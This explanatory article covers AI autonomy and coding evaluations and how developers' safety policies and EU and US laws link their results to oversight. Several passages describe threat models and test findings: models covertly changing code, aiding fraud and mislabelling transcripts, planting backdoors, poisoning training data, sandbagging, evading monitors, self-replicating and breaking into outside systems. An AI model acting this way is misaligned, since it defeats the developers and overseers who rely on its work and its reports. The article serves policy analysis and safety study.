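# Autonomy and coding evaluations as grounds for overseeing AI agents

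## What autonomy and coding evaluations are

Autonomy and coding evaluations test how well an AI model can carry out long technical jobs, mainly writing software and doing research, with little or no human help. AI developers run many of them before they release a model, and outside groups run others. The results inform decisions about how closely people should review the model's work, which systems it may access, how heavily its developer must guard it against theft, and sometimes whether to release it. It is hard to turn a score into one of these decisions because the same score may justify more oversight, less oversight, or neither, depending on what the test measured and how the harm in question would happen.

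### A coding agent under test

A coding agent is a language model with tools and a loop that let it write, run and change software over many steps. Suppose a company gives one the repository (all the source files) for its billing system and asks it to fix invoices dated 29 February, which show the wrong due date. The agent searches for the code that handles dates, edits a function and runs the project's existing tests. Two tests fail, so it reads the error messages, finds a second place where the code assumes a 365-day year and changes that too. It then runs the tests again and briefly reports what it did, having received no help since the request.

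To turn that job into a *task* in an evaluation, a test designer saves a copy of the repository from before the fix, writes down the goal and chooses a rule for *scoring*, often a set of hidden checks that run on the finished code. The attempt passes if the invoices now carry the right date and nothing else has broken. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the task and report a success rate.

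That score measures the model together with its *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and working loop. A poor scaffold can hide a good deal of the model's ability. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, through a better scaffold, better prompts, extra training or more attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing first), though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability, because it may be repeating solutions from its training data. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives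 this as the reason test designers try to keep their tasks off the public web.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. To gauge difficulty, evaluators use a *human baseline*, the time or score of people who attempted the same task. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed people with relevant expertise and expressed each model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

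Once models pass nearly everything in a test suite, it also stops separating stronger models from weaker ones, and evaluators call it *saturated*. This happened to METR's own suite, where most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A saturated test still shows a model's minimum ability, but not how far the model exceeds it.

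### Ability, propensity and safeguards

The billing task measures ability, which is what the agent can do when it is asked and tries. It gives almost no information about propensity, which is what the agent tends to do, including things nobody asked for. Two agents could fix the invoices equally well even if one of them also tended to quietly disable checks that got in its way.

Researchers test propensity differently, by putting the model in a situation where misconduct is possible or tempting and watching what it does. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues did this with simulated high-stakes jobs and recorded frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Because the scenarios were experimental, they show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

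A model's coding score doesn't reveal vulnerabilities in the safeguards around it, so safeguards need separate tests. In one such test, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic uses on its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Coding and autonomy evaluations test only what a model can do. Their results can still support an inability argument, which holds that a model that cannot do a harmful thing is safe in that respect, whatever its tendencies and however poor the monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a developer's safety case for agents with access to sensitive assets to rest heavily on this argument while the risk of sabotage is "merely plausible". As the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to need other support, including code review, access restrictions, monitoring,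 and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive.

### The 2023 tests and the if-then idea

This line of work began with the question of whether a language model agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles in the wild. ARC Evals, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, named these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. In March 2023 it published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), about its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Later that year it released its first public report, which it described as a pilot study. The team built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks relevant to these abilities. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals afterwards became a standalone nonprofit and took the name METR.

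METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers decide in advance what to do if a later model did better. A developer would say which abilities its current protections could handle, test regularly for early signs of abilities beyond those, and be ready to pause if it could not improve its protections in time. For replication, the main protection was information security strong enough to stop anyone, possibly including the model itself, from taking the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model gained this ability before that security was in place, the developer might confine it to extremely secure settings or pause further development.

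The general form is known as an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment paper states it as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with delay if necessary. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment. The second group expects to pay for little more than the tests. But the commitment depends on reliable tests, and METR said in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably caught early warnings without constant false alarms.

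Developers who test for autonomy are now concerned about sabotage by agents inside a company and the automation of AI research, as well as replication. All three dangers start from roughly the same technical ability but soon diverge.

### Operating on outside computers

For a model to spread beyond its developer's control, its weights first have to get past the developer's security. The copy then needs money and computing power. It has to install and run itself on new machines, and keep running while people try to shut it down. The damage comes only after these steps, for instance through cybercrime or a computer worm that can persuade people to let it in as well as exploit software.

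Tests can provide evidence about the middle steps of that chain. RepliBench, a later set of replication tests, has 86 tasks in 20 families. According to TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, the skills involved are passing identity checks, acquiring computing power, evading detection, and deploying successor agents. An ordinary coding score is indirect evidence about the same steps, since setting up servers and repairing broken installations is software work.

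The two ends of the chain depend on other factors. Whether the weights get out depends on the developer's security and, if the model is to do the copying, on its propensity to try. That propensity doesn't matter if a criminal group or hostile state steals the model and runs it, a case METR raised in 2023. The size of the damage depends on the world's defences. METR thought that replicating systems with even a few human helpers might be impractical to shut down, but also that a better-equipped society might one day contain them. It favoured testing despite this uncertainty because it saw no obvious upper limit on the harm if misaligned systems could replicate and resist shutdown. This is a reason to test early, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

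### Sabotage from inside a company

Developers use their own agents heavily, including on the code, data and experiments that shape the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight ways an agent in that position could make a later catastrophe more likely. The agent might plant a backdoor in code for a future model to use, poison that model's training data, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. It might also copy itself out of the company, in which case this danger overlaps with the previous one.

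Each of these requires roughly the same sequence of events. The organisation relies on the agent and gives it wide access. The agent then does something harmful, perhaps because of a settled goal, a goal that surfaces only in certain situations, or an innocent mistake at a very bad moment. Reviewers and monitors fail to stop it, and the effects last.

Coding scores are most directly relevant to the harmful act, since an agent that cannot do hard technical work reliably will struggle to build a working backdoor. They are also relevant to access, because companies hand over more work, and check less of it, as agents get better. Anthropic says in its report that it would think harm of this kind very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were always heavily involved in reviewing their work. If models routinely ran significant technical work with very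 little oversight, as senior employees do, Anthropic would think such harm "highly plausible", and the odds would then depend on the models' goals and on the monitoring.

Ordinary coding tests do not measure a model's ability to evade monitoring, which is a separate skill. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong guide to the August 2026 edition of the risk report, identifies the central claim as one about ability, namely that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight covertly. Much of the company's evidence about propensity is that it has looked for severe misalignment and not found any, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. A developer that loses confidence in its test of concealment should therefore give less weight to its evidence about propensity.

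### Automating AI research

The remaining danger is that if coding agents take over enough of the work of building AI, the field may start to move faster than people can supervise it or institutions can adapt to it. This could happen even if no agent misbehaves. Some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate would happen in months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

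Several things must happen before agents that score well on software tests lead to that outcome. The agents must be useful in a developer's real work, which involves large codebases and awkward handovers. They must also help with the rest of research: choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting results. These gains must then speed up overall progress, though a shortage of computing power might prevent this. Finally, the faster progress must cause harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it could. Destructive abilities might arrive before the defences against them, or the "oversight gap", the paper's term for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, might widen.

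Benchmarks provide evidence mainly about the first step in this chain. Most of them cover software engineering, as Chan and colleagues observe, and it is unclear how much good results translate into higher productivity given the frictions of a real workplace. Agents could also either weaken or strengthen oversight. They produce more code and experiments than people can read, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Coding scores cannot show which effect is larger, so Chan and colleagues propose measuring the later steps directly, for example by tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI errors get past review.

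A low score on these evaluations is less reassuring than it looks. In February Anthropic judged the risk from automated R&D very low and considered its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, far from able to automate research fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that AI research could speed up substantially well before full automation. If that is right, showing that a model cannot replace a researcher does not rule out the risk. Evaluators would have to show that the model is not speeding researchers up by much, which depends on what happens in their workplace.

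### What a pass and a fail are worth

Most tests of dangerous ability are deliberately easier than the task people fear, because staging that task would be slow, expensive or unsafe. If a model fails the easier test after a serious attempt to elicit the ability, it probably can't do the harder task, which supports lighter oversight against that particular danger. If it passes, evaluators lose that reassurance, but they still don't know whether the danger is present or how much more oversight would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests a buffer, so that stronger safeguards take effect when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

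Anthropic (2026) described being in this position when it rewrote its policy in February. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of weapons misuse was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower, more realistic studies did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. The company put the safeguards in place as a precaution and conceded that its uncertainty was a weak argument to offer others.

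Autonomy tests have also become less informative. That same month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out for its models was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though the model fell short of the threshold. By August, Anthropic was using a stronger model internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer showed gains in ability.

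## How developers' policies tie results to oversight

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on what they will do when their models become capable of serious harm. All three policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and include one for AI that does AI research. The companies use coding and autonomy results mainly for this threshold. None of them defines it by a test score, so staff have to weigh the scores with other evidence and decide whether a model fits the written description.

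### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its research threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because models are probably strongest there and the ability is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also very quickly bring about the other dangers the policy describes.

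Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five of what those staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at twice both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

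Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

If computing power in this example still only triples, because chips and data centres take time to build, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3), so AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace overall. Making researchers twice as productive might fall well short of that. Anthropic warns against confusing researchers' productivity with the pace of progress, since doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes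 out.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. The February wording referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. The July revision excluded cases in which AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the existing trend may continue.

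That is reasonable if the worry is runaway progress. But a company could have AI doing most of its research, with few people able to check the work, and still not meet the acceleration test. The replacement test would apply only once models could do every research job.

### What crossing the threshold calls for

Beside each threshold Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

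Anthropic's own plan for automated research includes what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the published constitution for its models. It would complete a set of "moonshot" security projects, launched by April, to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. It would also assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test its auditing methods by trying to defeat them. It would report the findings publicly, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

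The industry-wide recommendations say a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about level 4 on the five-level scale from the think tank RAND. The developer should make the same argument about its own insiders, up to the chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer has to consider whether they manipulated the evidence.

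Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations. Until February 2026 its policy promised adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

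If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

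The plan for Anthropic itself is also less binding than its wording suggests. It draws heavily on the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, and "not hard commitments".

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater sabotage or research-automation risks than any model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These rules matter for coding agents because a developer's own staff may use a model heavily for months before any customer does.

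If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must seek outside review, but only if the public report is too heavily redacted for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees an almost complete text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects members of Anthropic's board, approves the choice of reviewer and can request a review at other times. Reviewers can't block a model, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses much of the risk anyway.

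### From fixed tests to written arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, depended much more on particular tests. It treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards and named placeholder tasks for measuring it, benchmarked as "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". It also specified how much computing power to spend on elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Outsiders could in principle see whether a model had passed and whether Anthropic had kept its commitments.

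In October 2024 Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint, again based on software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. The company had concluded that the abilities it first chose were not dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

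The checkpoint made it easy to rule out both, since a model that can't reliably complete a few hours of programming can't do a junior researcher's job. But that job also involves choosing problems, noticing when an experiment has gone wrong and keeping a project going for months. Once models could do the short tasks, Anthropic had to argue about whether they could do the rest of the job, which is why its judgements had become more subjective by February 2026.

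In 2024 Anthropic explained why it was moving away from fixed tests. Tests chosen in advance might miss a new danger, or might indicate one long before it existed. The best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy describes several lapses. Staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones they thought better, then found that on one reading of the policy they should have amended it first. They had finished a round of testing three days late while improving their elicitation. In one field they had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict so precisely how ability would grow. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but they show that a precise rule can lead staff to use a worse test.

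From 2024, Anthropic therefore had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. The 2026 rewrite took the same approach to safeguards. Anthropic now thinks a fixed list of controls for future models would be too rigid, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. An outsider also needs to know far more to judge whether a company's argument is sound than to check whether it ran a named test.

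The rewrite also removed the threshold for entry-level research. Under the old policy, crossing it obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. The separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI now serves much of the same purpose, since it applies as soon as serious sabotage becomes plausible. But the new policy has no research threshold below full replacement or a doubling of progress. METR objected that research could speed up substantially before full automation, and that objection applies here too. Anthropic itself says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

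### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, which it last overhauled in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of ability that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

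OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. High calls for stronger security, and at Critical OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

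OpenAI's measure of pace is much more demanding than Anthropic's. If both used the 9-fold year in Anthropic's example as the baseline, Anthropic's doubling would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean a gain of more than 59,000-fold. This comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI would also recognise the speed-up late. At a fifth of the 2024 time, a new generation of models might take about four weeks, so if OpenAI waited several months to confirm the trend, it could have several new generations before it decided that the threshold had been crossed. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning.

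Several abilities closer to what autonomy tests usually measure have no thresholds. OpenAI puts long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and the undermining of safeguards in "research categories". It is still developing threat models and tests for these, and does not think they yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include being plausible, measurable and severe. An impressive result on a week-long software project would therefore count toward a threshold only as evidence about self-improvement or another tracked ability.

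The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

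### OpenAI's practice since August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a possible Critical finding for the first time, although the finding concerned hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations, and it now extended this to every use of Astra with tools. In the new system, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they should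 pause the work. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI tightened its controls before it was certain of Astra's rating. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and said Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI also tightened the controls because other models it had developed had recently broken into an outside company's systems during a test.

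The same episode led OpenAI to reconsider its framework. The company said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. No rewritten framework appears to have followed by early December, but OpenAI did publish two documents about its practice.

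OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and said it was still working on a framework for them.

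OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the policy in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training runs without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

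The move to staff use is a large step because a coding agent may then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, while others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Once the model is in use, OpenAI monitors all of its activity. By default, staff using Codex must also turn on an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them. Before a public release, OpenAI tests more widely, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from the internal stage. If the evidence is inadequate, it may stop training or withhold the model, 日本時事新聞 reports.

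Much of this oversight now applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI routinely monitors frontier models in most settings, and the tests done before staff use a model examine its tendencies as much as its abilities. Misreading an autonomy score therefore does less harm, because OpenAI will still be monitoring a model it has underestimated. The thresholds still matter for more consequential decisions, such as whether to halt development.

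### Google DeepMind, and the three compared

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework recommends security at about RAND's level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. Google DeepMind also committed to reviewing a safety case before large-scale internal use of models at these levels, because a model that speeds up research can create risk without being released to the public.

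| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | Critical: superhuman research-scientist agent | Models could do the work of any AI research team at Google, at comparable cost |
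| Main response | Logging, security projects, alignment assessment, risk reports and some outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: halt until safeguards exist | Security at about RAND level 3 or 4, with a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |

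Of the three policies, only OpenAI's has a research threshold that is both explicitly below full automation and independent of any measure of overall progress. That threshold should therefore be the first to trigger, but it is also hard to apply.

### Vague thresholds and self-judgement

OpenAI has no direct standard for its High threshold because nobody has measured the effect of giving every researcher at an AI company a capable mid-career engineer. The effect would also vary by company, since extra engineers would help much more in a laboratory with a backlog of unwritten code than in one where researchers mostly wait for computing power. The 2024 baseline gets harder to use each year, as staff forget how they worked then and new colleagues arrive who never worked that way. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold, even with the same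 productivity data.

Anthropic's threshold has similar gaps. Someone has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help and decide whether it is "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the difference. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" leaves as much room for judgement and does not include a number.

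Vagueness matters more when the company that interprets the threshold also bears the burden of crossing it. OpenAI said its new security work in August brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and a halt at the Critical level would set that research back far more. A company that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold therefore has a reason to decide that it falls just short. Executives make the final judgement at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

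Outsiders may not know who assesses the risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

The companies have a good case for flexible thresholds. Anthropic's early experience showed that fixed tests go out of date and can reward compliance over good measurement. But this is an argument about what evidence to use, and it doesn't show that the developer should be the judge of that evidence. With enough access and expertise, an independent body could assess a written safety argument as well as it could check a test score. Anthropic largely agrees, saying its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments were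 adequate.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. OpenAI has also called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, arguing that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the threshold would lie or what a developer would have to do to pass.

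## How laws and governments use the results

The European Union, California and New York have turned parts of the companies' voluntary policies into law. Under these laws, an evaluation can help determine whether a model is covered, the developer may have to run and report one, or the results can serve as evidence that a developer broke its own published policy. The EU's AI Act uses evaluations both to identify risky models and to check what developers do about them. California and New York identify models by the computing power used to train them, and leave most decisions about testing to the developer.

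### Which models the laws cover

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

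Autonomy is one factor the European Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, start with the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission advises that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for models that underlie AI agents. A model that was cheap to train but could work unaided for days might face the strictest duties because of its test results.

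The annex doesn't set a passing score or give weights to the criteria. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the decision should rest on an overall assessment. A developer whose model is above the computing threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and a developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing such a risk can ask for a reassessment.

California's Senate Bill 53 determines which developers it covers by training compute and revenue, not test results. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Fine-tuning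 and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions. The legislature's original version combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

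### What the EU requires developers to test

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't mention coding or autonomy, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

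Signatories to the Code must assess every systemic-risk model for four risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code links systemic risk to abilities such as working autonomously, planning over long periods, evading oversight, self-replicating and automating AI research. It also lists tendencies such as seeking power or resisting changes to the model's goals. A developer that measured only how well its agent writes software would therefore cover a small part of what the Code lists.

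The Code also requires signatories to elicit a model's abilities well enough to keep the risk of underestimating them low, which includes guarding against sandbagging. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

The results go to the Commission's AI Office in a report that signatories normally submit before the model goes on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where much of the equivalent information goes to the public. Reporting to a regulator lets it see details that a company wouldn't publish, but outside researchers can't check how the regulator interprets them.

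The AI Act's duties on model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. DLA Piper calls August 2026 the "original" date for most of the Act's remaining provisions, including the rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the duties on model developers.

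The EU AI Act is weakest on models that a company keeps for itself. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to any product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A research agent used only inside the laboratory that developed it could fall within that exclusion.

### What California and New York require

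Neither state prescribes a coding or autonomy test. A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards follow, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of any third-party involvement. An ordinary system card can satisfy this requirement, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

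These laws address autonomy through their definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, including escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Evidence that an agent can complete long technical jobs alone is relevant to both. Automated AI research is not on the list, so a company whose agents were speeding up its research faster than staff could check the work would have to assess that danger only if it could lead to one of the listed harms.

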